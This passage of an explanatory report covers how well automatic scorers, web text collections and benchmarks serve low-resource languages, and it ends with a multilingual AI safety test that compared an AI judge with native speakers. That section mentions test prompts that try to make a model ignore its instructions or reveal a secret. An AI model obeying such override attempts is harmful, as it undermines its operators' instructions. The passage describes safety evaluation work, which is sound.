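| Igbo | 0.188 | 0.574 |
| Somali | 0.357 | 0.510 |
| Kikuyu | 0.247 | 0.317 |
| Yorùbá | 0.231 | 0.280 |
| Luo | 0.161 | 0.174 |
| isiXhosa | −0.030 | 0.130 |
| Twi | 0.026 | 0.060 |

In the other four directions, AfriCOMET reached 0.580 for English to Egyptian Arabic, 0.534 for Moroccan Arabic to French, 0.531 for English to French and 0.414 for Yorùbá to English.

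The adaptation helped a great deal in Hausa and Igbo. In Twi, which was not among the encoder's 17 languages, the scorer was close to useless. The correlation for isiXhosa was probably low because the translations were so good, with a median rating of 100, that the scorer had little to rank. In Swahili, the usual translation system made almost no errors, so the researchers switched to a weaker one, whose median adequacy rating was under 59. This helped the scorer, because translations are easier to rank when some are terrible and others excellent. A correlation therefore depends on the test set as well as the scorer.

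AfriCOMET's correlation also depends on the subject of the text. In Yorùbá, it was 0.419 on texts about information technology and 0.206 on news. A good result on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that the metric will work well on medical leaflets.

### Sixty-three thousand ratings of news

The obvious remedy was to collect ratings in the languages themselves. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 across 13 languages. They had several systems, usually six, translate 1,500 sentences from the news site Global Voices. For each of 12 languages, two native speakers with degrees, chosen by a trial task, rated about 6,600 translations for adequacy. For the thirteenth, Emakhuwa, spoken in Mozambique, the researchers collected only a test set of 930 ratings.

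Both raters scored 300 of the translations so that the researchers could measure their agreement. Agreement was too low in Igbo, isiZulu and Lingala for a fair test, so Li and colleagues used those ratings only for training. In the other ten languages, they compared SSA-COMET, their new scorer, with a later version of AfriCOMET. The figures are again Spearman correlations, and neither scorer used a reference.

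| Language | Agreement between the two raters | AfriCOMET 1.1 | SSA-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.776 | 0.655 | 0.734 |
| Luo | 0.724 | 0.644 | 0.728 |
| Wolof | 0.648 | 0.407 | 0.689 |
| Twi | 0.772 | 0.561 | 0.659 |
| Ewe | 0.612 | 0.483 | 0.632 |
| Amharic | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.591 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.513 | 0.473 | 0.561 |
| Yorùbá | 0.520 | 0.424 | 0.529 |
| Hausa | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.428 |
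| Emakhuwa | 0.580 | 0.134 | 0.237 |

In most of these languages, SSA-COMET agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Its score for Hausa was only 0.428, but two Hausa speakers reached only 0.476 with each other.

This comparison somewhat favors the model. The same two people per language rated both the training and the test translations, which came from the same news site and the same translation systems, so the model may have picked up their personal habits. Li and colleagues also removed ratings that clashed sharply with a count of letter sequences shared with a human reference. Some of those ratings were surely careless, but in other cases the rater may have noticed something that software tends to miss.

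The new ratings helped most in Wolof, where the correlation rose from 0.407 to 0.689. In Twi, the correlation was 0.060 in 2023 and 0.659 with the new ratings, but AfriCOMET 1.1 had already reached 0.561 on this test without them. Its newer encoder, trained on 76 languages, may explain part of the rise to 0.561. The test also changed, using translations from six systems of varying quality instead of one. The earlier test sets had only about 100 to 200 rated translations per direction, so their correlations have a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way.

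Emakhuwa was in neither the encoder's 76 languages nor the training ratings. Scoring translations into Emakhuwa was feasible, though, since two speakers' scores agreed at 0.580 and the general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.481 after seeing five rated examples.

### The yearly contest at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for systems that score translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entrants also scored an African test set by Li and colleagues, which has 12,768 ratings in 11 translation directions. Most entrants' scores had a correlation below 0.4 with those ratings, and in Emakhuwa correlations fell to about 0.1. The strongest trained entry, which had learned from ratings in earlier WMT contests, did about as well as chrF, a 2015 formula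 that counts letter sequences shared with a human reference. SSA-COMET averaged 0.579 on its own, similar test set, probably mainly because it had ratings in those African languages.

The main contest that year covered 16 translation directions, and Maasai was the only sub-Saharan language. Lavie and colleagues average its results with those for Italian because neither had reference translations. One of their measures is how often a scorer agrees with human raters about which of two translation systems is better, adjusted for how clear the difference is. Guessing scores about 0.5. CometKiwi scored 0.517, and the best entry, a prompted general language model, scored 0.764.

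The organisers also ran two controls. One scored translations from the source text alone and got 0.501. The other used only the translation and got 0.593, better than CometKiwi, which used both texts. A scorer can evidently do passably in such a contest by judging how the output reads, which also misleads human readers.

The WMT26 contest, held in October 2026, covered 21 translation directions. The languages included Egyptian Arabic and Northern Sámi, which is spoken in northern Scandinavia, but no sub-Saharan language. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reprints results for eight of the directions. For single passages, scorers were judged by how well differences between their scores tracked differences between human ratings. CometKiwi reached 0.426 on this measure, and the best official entry, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.736. The contest did not test scorers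 in Wolof or Twi, though the newest ones may well be better in those languages too.

### What a correlation of 0.5 catches

Suppose a health ministry translates 1,000 messages and 100 of them are bad. It can afford to have 200 checked, so it flags the 200 with the lowest scores. The counts below are made up, assuming that scores and true quality both follow bell curves.

| Correlation between score and quality | Bad messages flagged | Bad messages missed | Good messages flagged |
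|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flagging at random) | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 69 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 49 | 149 |
| 0.7 | 69 | 31 | 131 |

At 0.5, roughly the figure for Yorùbá, the ministry catches half of the bad messages, and three out of four flags are false alarms. At 0.2, close to the figure for Emakhuwa, it does only a little better than flagging at random. Even at 0.7, the figure for Wolof or Luo, nearly a third of the bad messages go out.

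To catch 90 of the 100 bad messages at a correlation of 0.5, the ministry would have to flag about 600 of the 1,000, so it might as well have all of them read.

It also has to choose a cut-off, and a cut-off that works in one language may not work in another. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) sets a separate one for each direction, keeping a translation only if

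score(source, translation) ≥ γ_d

where γ_d is the threshold for direction d. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, propose instead to rescale the scores so that their distributions line up across languages. A ministry that took a threshold from Swahili and applied it to Twi might flag nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The table also depends on the assumption that the scorer's mistakes are scattered, so that any bad message has some chance of being flagged. If the scorer cannot detect a certain kind of error, the 49 missed messages may all contain that error, which would be a silent systematic failure.

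### Errors that a score can miss

For WMT25, Tan and colleagues built a set of translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that popular scorers, including CometKiwi, often gave these translations high scores.

Translation systems also sometimes produce the wrong language, dialect or script. In the same contest, some wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal), or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation detected no major problem. The organisers then tested how well scorers could pick out catastrophic translations, meaning those a human had rated below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if a scorer flags most of the catastrophic translations and few others.

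| Language | Second human rater | CometKiwi | Control that never saw the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 55% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 58% | 18% |

The 84 percent for Arabic is less impressive than it looks. The control could reach 76 percent without seeing any translations, presumably because so many were catastrophic that flagging every one scored well. The organisers also used the human ratings to pick each scorer's best threshold, which a user without ratings could not do.

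Scoring without a reference is probably also weak at catching wrong numbers and lost negations. If "do not give this to children under two" loses its "not", almost every other word still matches, and the numbers the encoder produces for the sentence may hardly change. The correlations for African languages do not measure how often this happens, because the raters counted a wrong dose as a mistranslation, along with every other wrong word. The doctors saw a middle label on the antibiotic sentence, which gives some reason for concern.

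Scorers can also share the biases of the systems they check. Another WMT25 test set paired masculine and feminine translations of sentences that didn't specify a worker's gender. Every scorer in the analysis gave the two versions significantly different scores, though for some the gap was small. Most scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine version higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. A system that always translates "nurse" as feminine could therefore score well for doing so.

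A scorer still returns an ordinary-looking score for a language it was not trained on, and the user gets no warning that the score means little.

### Checking the scorer needs speakers too

Before a score can be trusted in a language, people who read that language have to compare it with their own judgement of the translations to see whether low scores identify bad ones. But a score is usually wanted because too few such people are available.

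Human ratings are needed to tell how well a metric works in a given language, because a list of the encoder's training languages does not show this. Kikuyu, Luo and Twi were all missing from the training languages of AfriCOMET's first encoder, but the metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.317 in Kikuyu and 0.060 in Twi.

Developers have tried to build scorers without help from speakers of the language. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) entered a scorer for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, missing words, stray Sámi words and fragments of the source text. They admit that this is far from a real test set. Good translation systems seldom drop words at random, so a scorer that detects this damage may still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

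In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), the machine-made data for African languages scored about as well as human translations on reference-free metrics. But metrics that compare output with a reference suggested that quality was still lower than for European and Asian languages. Both kinds of metric came from the same model families, so neither could resolve this discrepancy, and the paper calls for expert human annotators.

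Even a suspicious result can be hard to interpret without human ratings. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted a language model to score the WMT26 entries before any human ratings were out. Translations that people had written from scratch ranked 20th in Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether these translations were unpolished or whether the model penalised them for departing from the structure of the source, as good translators often do.

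Finding qualified raters is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them. Wang and colleagues had to drop languages for lack of qualified raters. Li and colleagues paid a rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents each. At that rate, two people could each rate 300 translations for a total of a little over $100, not counting recruitment and training.

### The case for using imperfect scores

Defenders of these scores can argue that they are useful even when they are wrong about individual sentences. A ministry choosing between two translation systems needs to know only their average quality. If the scorer's mistakes on single sentences are random, averaging over 1,000 sentences reduces the error about thirtyfold, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of sentences. The WMT25 results fit this argument, since prompted language models did poorly on single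 passages but were among the best at ranking whole systems.

Averaging does not remove a bias, though, and developers can introduce one by tuning translation systems to score highly. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned this way, the ranking accuracy of one reference-free scorer, MetricX-25-QE, rose from 0.681 to 0.747. A ministry comparing two systems should therefore not use a score that either developer used in training.

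The argument for using the scores to direct scarce reviewers is stronger. In the invented example, a reviewer who reads 200 messages at random finds 20 bad ones, while one who reads the 200 lowest-scoring messages finds 51 if the correlation is 0.5 and 31 if it is 0.2. Most of the flags are false alarms, but the reviewer finds more errors in the same number of hours, which matters when a language has only one available reviewer.

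For *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), researchers had people translate questions about stories into Amharic, then manually inspected every translation that SSA-COMET scored below 0.65. Many of the flagged translations were fine, but the researchers also found and corrected a few real mistakes by the translators. Because they inspected only low-scoring translations, they could not tell how many mistakes had scored above 0.65.

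## Text collections in languages their makers could not read

Translation systems, chatbots and the encoders inside quality scorers learn languages from text that software gathers from the web. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A team that builds a collection in a hundred languages can usually read only a few of them, so it relies on a language filter, a program that predicts the language of each page or line. Whatever the filter labels as Wolof becomes the Wolof collection. If the label is wrong, a team that can't read Wolof is unlikely to notice, and every model trained on the collection learns from the mislabeled text.

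### A hundred lines from each of 205 collections

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had people read and check five widely used datasets. Three of the datasets, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, pair sentences with their supposed translations, which translation systems learn from. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, hold text in one language at a time. Each dataset has a separate collection for every language or language pair. The researchers audited 205 of these collections, prioritizing the smallest and those in languages for which they could find speakers.

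They recruited 51 volunteers from language-technology research, who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each collection, one volunteer read about 100 random lines, or all of them if there were fewer, and sorted them into four categories:

- *Correct*, with separate codes for natural sentences, very short phrases and boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634".
- *Incorrect translation*, where both sentences are in the right language but differ in meaning.
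- *Wrong language*.
- *Not language*, such as product codes and broken characters.

The raters also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. Kreutzer and colleagues asked them to be lenient, for example by accepting a translation that conveyed most of the meaning, so the true quality is probably lower than reported.

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and in 87 of the 205 fewer than half of the lines were correct. Some of the fifteen collections were tiny. CCAligned had 12 sentence pairs in English and Silesian, a minority language of Poland. But it had 88,441 in English and Wolof, and in that sample 95 percent of the lines were not language and 18 percent were pornographic. A hundred lines are too few to tell a collection that is 85 percent correct from one that is 90 percent correct, but they are enough to identify one as bad as the Wolof collection.

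Other collections held real text in the wrong language. Much of the Shona collection in mC4 was in Kinyarwanda, a related language, and much of the Hawaiian collection was in Twi, an unrelated one. In JW300, another dataset the researchers checked for wrong labels, the "Zambian Sign Language" collection consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves.

The faults in WikiMatrix were harder to see. Its makers used software to find matching sentences in Wikipedia, but the software often paired sentences that had the same form and stated different facts. One English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while its Dutch "translation" named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. On average, 68 percent of the lines in the 20 audited WikiMatrix collections were incorrect translations. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that a system trained on such pairs may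 learn to produce fluent translations with the wrong facts, which are the errors users are least likely to notice. They did not test whether this happens.

### Why the averages looked better

Researchers had been using these datasets for some time, and most of the problems had gone unreported. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let q_l be the share of correct lines in language l, n_l the number of lines in that language and L the number of languages. There are two natural ways to average:

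per-language average = (1/L) × Σ q_l

per-sentence average = Σ (n_l × q_l) / Σ n_l

Suppose a dataset has a million English lines, 99 percent of them correct, and 1,000 lines in each of nine small languages, 10 percent of them correct. The per-line average is 98 percent, but the per-language average is 19 percent. Someone who read 100 random lines from the whole dataset would see, on average, about one line from the nine small languages combined, and would conclude that the data was excellent.

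The real datasets show the same gap, though a smaller one.

| Dataset | Correct lines, per-language average | Correct lines, per-sentence average | Collections under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |

A random line from mC4 has a better than 63 percent chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, all of which were nearly perfect. The per-sentence figure is a reasonable one for a developer who mainly wants a model to work in English and Spanish. It is no use to a Shona speaker. (The per-language figures are not fair estimates for whole datasets either, because the researchers went looking for small collections.)

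Averaging can explain why the errors in mC4 and OSCAR went unnoticed, but not those in CCAligned or WikiMatrix, where only about half of the lines were correct even by the more favorable measure. Anyone who had read a hundred random lines would have seen that something was wrong. The makers of CCAligned had people check six languages, but only for whether the software had matched the right web pages, which it had in over 90 percent of cases. The software can match the right pages and still pair the wrong lines within them. The makers then trained translation systems for six European languages on the data, and these compared well with systems trained on rival datasets.

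A system can evidently pass such a test even when much of its training data is bad. CCAligned had 58 million English-Italian sentence pairs, and only 36 percent of those sampled were correct. At that rate, it still had about 20 million good pairs, whereas a language with 10,000 pairs would have only 3,600. A test on large languages is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do on small ones, even when the data is equally dirty in both. In most of the datasets, the smaller collections also tended to be dirtier.

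### What people who don't know the language can see

Kreutzer and colleagues could not find speakers of many of the languages, so volunteers made educated guesses using dictionaries and web searches. To test how good such guesses were, the researchers had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work. In ten CCAligned collections, the two groups agreed 79 percent of the time on whether a line was correct. The researchers call this strong evidence that people can annotate well without being proficient in a language.

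The figure is less impressive when compared with the score a volunteer could have got by giving every line the same answer. If 94 percent of a collection is bad, marking every line as bad gives 94 percent accuracy. The third column of this table gives the accuracy of a volunteer who knew whether most lines were good or bad and gave every line that answer.

| Language paired with English | Correct lines, according to the main audit | Same answer for every line | Non-speaker |
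|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 58% | 58% | 91% |
| Chinese (Taiwan) | 46% | 54% | 81% |
| Chinese (mainland) | 57% | 57% | 79% |
| Afrikaans | 63% | 63% | 77% |
| Turkish | 45% | 55% | 64% |
| Kurdish | 37% | 63% | 71% |
| Yorùbá | 35% | 65% | 72% |
| Italian | 36% | 64% | 69% |
| Bambara | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Javanese | 5% | 95% | 92% |

On average, the same answer for every line would have been right 67 percent of the time, so the non-speakers gained about 12 points by looking at the lines. Most of that gain came in Spanish, Chinese and Afrikaans. In Turkish, Kurdish, Yorùbá and Italian, the gain was only 5 to 9 points.

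But the lazy volunteer has to know in advance that almost none of the "Bambara" collection is usable. The method is useful because a person who knows no Bambara can establish this within an hour or two, something the collection's makers had not done. The same person cannot be relied on, though, to pick out the bad lines in a collection that is half good.

People who do not speak a language can still detect several kinds of error in a text collection. Anyone who can read the script can usually tell that a line is not language. A quick check of how people normally write the language is enough to identify a line in the wrong script. Non-speakers can also compare the numbers in a translated pair. If one sentence has 24 March and the other has 14 November, the pair is wrong. A web search for a sentence often leads to the original page, whose address or headline may name the language. A word mistranslated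 once is often mistranslated throughout a collection, so a volunteer who looks it up in a dictionary once will recognise the error afterwards.

None of these clues helps much with a grammatical sentence that has the wrong meaning, and they can fail with closely related languages or dialects. Non-speakers did far better on OSCAR, which has no translations and so gave them no meanings to compare. They matched the speakers 98 percent of the time there, even with finer categories.

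The audit also did not estimate how much of the text had been written by machines, a fault in the text that even speakers may struggle to identify. A machine-translated page in passable Yorùbá would have counted as correct.

### How the language filters fared

Removing the bad lines with software would take much less work than having people do it. Kreutzer and colleagues tried this on the CCAligned lines that their volunteers had already sorted. CLD3, the filter Google had used for mC4, was poor at separating lines in the right languages from the rest, with an average precision of 40.6 percent.

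A newer type of filter did better. The researchers applied it to the collections in which fewer than half of the lines were correct, and the median share of correct lines rose from 13.8 to 43.9 percent. But the filter also removed 77.5 percent of the correct lines. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the share of correct lines rose from 8 to 80 percent, and in Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya, it rose from 2 to 33 percent. Both collections shrank from about 22,000 lines to 3,000 or fewer, which is probably too few to train a translation system.

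Even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can fill a rare language's collection with pages in other languages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter labels 99.99 percent of English pages correctly and mislabels the remaining one in 10,000 as Wolof. Out of a billion English pages, it will put 100,000 into the Wolof collection. If the web has 10,000 real Wolof pages and the filter finds every one, the collection will still be only 9 percent Wolof.

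A typical filter also has to choose from a fixed list of languages. If it was not trained on Kinyarwanda, it will assign every Kinyarwanda page to whichever language on its list looks most similar. The people who use the filter cannot read either language, so they will not notice this systematic error.

Filters also cannot help with sentence pairs that are in the right languages but are not correct translations of each other. Such pairs made up 29 percent of the CCAligned lines and 68 percent of the WikiMatrix lines, averaged by language.

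### Better labels since 2021

Later filters have dealt with some of these problems. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) describes a filter with more than 2,000 labels, including some for common kinds of rubbish, such as badly scanned PDFs and text in the wrong character encoding. Because it covers more languages, it should assign fewer pages to the wrong one. The filter was used to produce collections for 1,275 combinations of language and script.

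They then audited 653 of these collections themselves, reading up to 20 pages from each. On average, 93 percent of the text was in the right language, and in at least half of the collections, all of it was. The older OSCAR had a similar average, 87 percent, but over only 51 collections, so the main improvement seems to be that good labels now cover many more languages.

The 93 percent, however, is a score for the language labels, not the quality of the text. Finding native speakers for so many languages was impractical, so Kargaran and colleagues checked the labels using clues such as the language code in a web address, a country's flag or a postal address. A page of nonsense on a website marked as Greenlandic would therefore pass. The researchers left out the languages they could not identify, which may well have been among the worst. Many of the collections are also tiny, with a median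 of 14 documents.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that researchers at HPLT, a European project, read a sample of 200 documents in each of 22 languages that they spoke. For most languages, between 0 and 3 percent of documents were in the wrong language. The exceptions were Asturian (31 percent), Scottish Gaelic (11 percent) and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian (7 percent). On average, about 10 percent of documents looked unnatural, and in some languages up to 30 percent did.

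Speakers checked 23 languages in the next major version, and *HPLT 3.0* (2025) again reports low rates of wrong-language text, with two notable exceptions. The Bosnian collection was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian one often contained Spanish. Filters evidently still have trouble telling closely related languages apart. Both audits covered only languages for which the project had speakers, and in those languages somebody would probably have noticed a bad collection anyway.

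Old datasets stay in use after better ones appear. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes a language model for Yiddish whose developers considered using the Yiddish part of mC4. They checked hundreds of its websites by hand and estimated that only 42.2 percent of the documents were genuine, high-quality Yiddish from sources they could validate. That share was low enough that they built their own collection. It is not comparable with the figures from Kreutzer and colleagues, who used a less strict standard.

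### Does dirty text make worse systems?

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across the 21 languages they could compare, the share of correct lines correlated at 0.44 with how well the model translated into English. The amount of data correlated more strongly, at 0.66. Multiplying the two gives roughly the number of good lines, which was the best predictor, at 0.73. With only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

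An experiment in Basque gives some reason to doubt that cleaning is worth the effort. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built a collection from 33 good Basque websites they had picked by hand. Native speakers then judged 100 documents from it and 100 from each of two automatically filtered collections, without knowing which collection each document came from. They rated 66 percent of the documents from the hand-picked sites as high quality, compared with less than a third of those from each filtered collection.

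Artetxe and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each collection and tested each model on five tasks, such as identifying the topic of a text or the opinion in a tweet. The model trained on the hand-picked text averaged 66.5, slightly below the 67.2 and 67.9 of the models trained on filtered text. The hand-picked text was mostly news, which prepares a model poorly for analyzing tweets. They conclude that the size and variety of a collection probably matter more than its cleanliness.

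This is a good argument against discarding half of a small collection to clean it up, but Basque had much better data than Wolof. Its filtered collections were large and perhaps a third of their documents were very good, whereas CCAligned's Wolof sample had nothing worth keeping. The tasks also only required the model to classify or find text. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that quality may matter more for writing text, which a translation system has to do. A model that has read a lot of boilerplate can still learn to recognise an angry tweet, but one trained on thousands of mismatched sentences may produce more of them.

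### One correct sentence in fifty

Developers need a reliable test to find out whether bad data has harmed a translation system. For low-resource languages, they often compare the system's output with the human translations in FLORES+, a set of English sentences that people have translated into more than 200 languages. The benchmark's creators hired professional translators and reviewers, and claimed a quality score of over 90 percent.

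For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had the translations rechecked in four languages: Japanese, Asante Twi, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, which is spoken in northern Myanmar. In each language, one native speaker with a good command of English compared the first 50 sentences with their translations, marked any errors and graded them as minor, major or critical (making the translation unfit for use).

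The creators of the benchmark had not explained how they calculated their quality score, so Taguchi and colleagues devised a formula of their own:

score = (3 × C + 2 × E_minor + 1 × E_major) / (3 × N)

Here C is the number of correct sentences, E_minor and E_major are the numbers of sentences with minor and major errors, and N is the total. Sentences with critical errors score zero. They calculated a second score that subtracts penalty points for errors in proportion to the number of words.

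| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Score | Score by the second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Under the first formula, a set of translations in which every sentence had one minor slip would score only 67, so a score of 64 or 70 does not prove that the original claim of 90 was false. Asante Twi passes under the second formula. Some of the errors are also matters of convention. The South Azerbaijani reader marked 29 sentences for spelling and repeatedly complained of a missing invisible character that separates certain letters, but writers of the language vary in their spelling. Each language had only one reader, so it is unknown how many of these judgements a second speaker would have shared.

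The Jinghpaw result is too bad to be explained by how strict the reader was. A different reader might have changed a few of the 50 verdicts, but could hardly have raised the number of correct sentences from one to 45. In one of the English sentences, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because of the need to balance the right to protest with the growing traffic. According to the native speaker, the Jinghpaw translation tells people to organise the houses that blocked the way.

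The English sentences were part of the problem. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, because the region does not have four seasons. A reviewer might have accepted a clumsy translation of such a sentence because they had no better one to suggest. Taguchi and colleagues also cite a 2024 project that found and corrected faults in the FLORES translations for four African languages, so the problem is probably not limited to Jinghpaw.

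A faulty benchmark can lead developers to choose the worse system. Taguchi and colleagues further trained an existing translation model, mainly on Jinghpaw folktales, dictionary examples and filtered web text. They scored it with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. For translation into Jinghpaw, the model's score on the FLORES+ benchmark fell from 10.97 to 3.60, while its score on a set of 222 everyday dialogue sentences rose from 16.95 to 23.01.

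Bad reference translations are one possible explanation for the fall. Another is that training on folktales made the model worse at news and encyclopaedic writing, which make up much of FLORES+. Telling the two apart would require a corrected Jinghpaw version of FLORES+, but the correction was so slow that the researchers stopped after the first 50 sentences.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Machines wrote some of the text that these collections draw on. Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, had a Wikipedia edition for about two decades. On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides whether to open or close language editions, accepted a proposal to close it. In a statement reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee explained that only one or two Greenlandic users had ever contributed. Most articles were short or unintelligible.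 Some of the text came from experimental translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense.

One active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete this material. That amounts to native-speaker or expert review with a single reviewer, while anyone could add another page in a minute. The people adding pages could not judge them, and few people with that ability were active on the site. The committee decided that the edition risked harming the language and moved what was left to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

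Other small editions have similar trouble. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40 and 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also looked at the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. The African figures are impressions rather than the result of a sampling audit, though they come from people who work on the pages.

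Uncorrected machine-translated Wikipedia pages matter more for small languages because there is little other text to train on. In GlotCC, Wikipedia supplies less than 0.5 percent of the documents in languages with more than a million documents each, but 27 to 29 percent in languages with between 100 and 10,000. If half of a small language's Wikipedia is uncorrected machine translation, those pages alone could make up about one in seven documents in that language's collection.

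A model that trains on these pages learns the errors of an earlier translation system as if they were normal usage. Someone may then use the new model to write more Wikipedia articles. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is, and enough good text from other sources would weaken it.

Language filters are unlikely to stop the cycle. Machine-translated Greenlandic has Greenlandic words and endings, so a filter is likely to label it Greenlandic. Kargaran and colleagues also trained their filter mainly on text from Wikipedia and from news and religious websites. For a language whose Wikipedia is full of machine translation, the filter may have been trained partly on the pages it should reject.

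Closing an edition does not remove its pages from existing datasets. The mC4 dataset draws on 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, and a developer who downloads an old collection today gets the pages as they were when the crawler copied them.

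## Native speakers and AI judges in ten-language safety tests

A company that offers a chatbot in Telugu, a language of southern India, needs to know whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests as reliably in Telugu as in English. The trained scorers for African languages can't test this, because they only rate translations. Telugu speakers could read the answers, but there may be thousands of answers, and the company may not employ anyone who speaks Telugu. Many developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answers. It is fast and cheap, but it returns a verdict even in a language it handles poorly.

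In early 2025, government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union compared an AI judge with their own fluent speakers, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise. The institutes tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The full set had 699 prompts per language, but some languages were tested with fewer, such as Cantonese with 148.

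A third model judged every answer. Annotators from the institutes then gave their own verdicts and, where they disagreed with the judge, wrote down why.

### How to prompt a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains a role, a rubric and an output format. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) includes a prompt for checking answers to questions about a passage. The model's role is to evaluate answers in a named language. The rubric is correctness according to the passage, regardless of the answer's length. The output is a one- or two-sentence justification and the word "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions are in English even when the answer is in Thai.

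In the joint exercise, the judge decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An answer could give facts about a crime and still be acceptable if it did not enable or encourage the crime. An answer that opened with a refusal and then complied did not count as a refusal. For attempts to override a model's instructions, the judge answered a specific question about each response, such as whether it had revealed a secret.

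### Disagreement by language

Vij and colleagues measured disagreement with a simple ratio:

discrepancy rate = verdicts on which judge and annotator differ / all verdicts

| Language | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Japanese is at the top of the table and Kiswahili is near the bottom, which is surprising because AI developers have far more Japanese text to train on. But the table is a poor ranking of the judge's language skills, for several reasons.

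Many answers were not in the language of the test. One model answered over 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62 percent of the answers in one Japanese test were also in English. The Telugu rate therefore partly measures how well the judge reads English.

The prompts also differed between languages. Attempts to override instructions caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out.

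The disagreement rates may also combine disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusals. The French team reports that the judge and annotators agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time but disagreed about refusals in 8 percent of cases. The 8.3 percent rate for French is probably mostly disagreement about refusals, which matters less than disagreement about whether an answer was harmful.

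Finally, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. People tend to go along with a verdict they have already read, so the true rates may well be higher.

### More than half of the bad answers

The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts, which it put to both models. Adding the two models together gives these figures for acceptability:

| | Annotators: acceptable | Annotators: unacceptable |
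|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 741 of the 800 answers, or 93 percent. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 86 percent of the time, because the annotators rejected only 111. The judge accepted 59 of those 111, more than half.

A developer relying on this judge would have concluded that 6.5 percent of answers were unacceptable, while the annotators found that 13.9 percent were. An error that large could distort a comparison between languages, because the annotators found that no language trailed English by more than about 10 to 15 percent in its share of acceptable answers.

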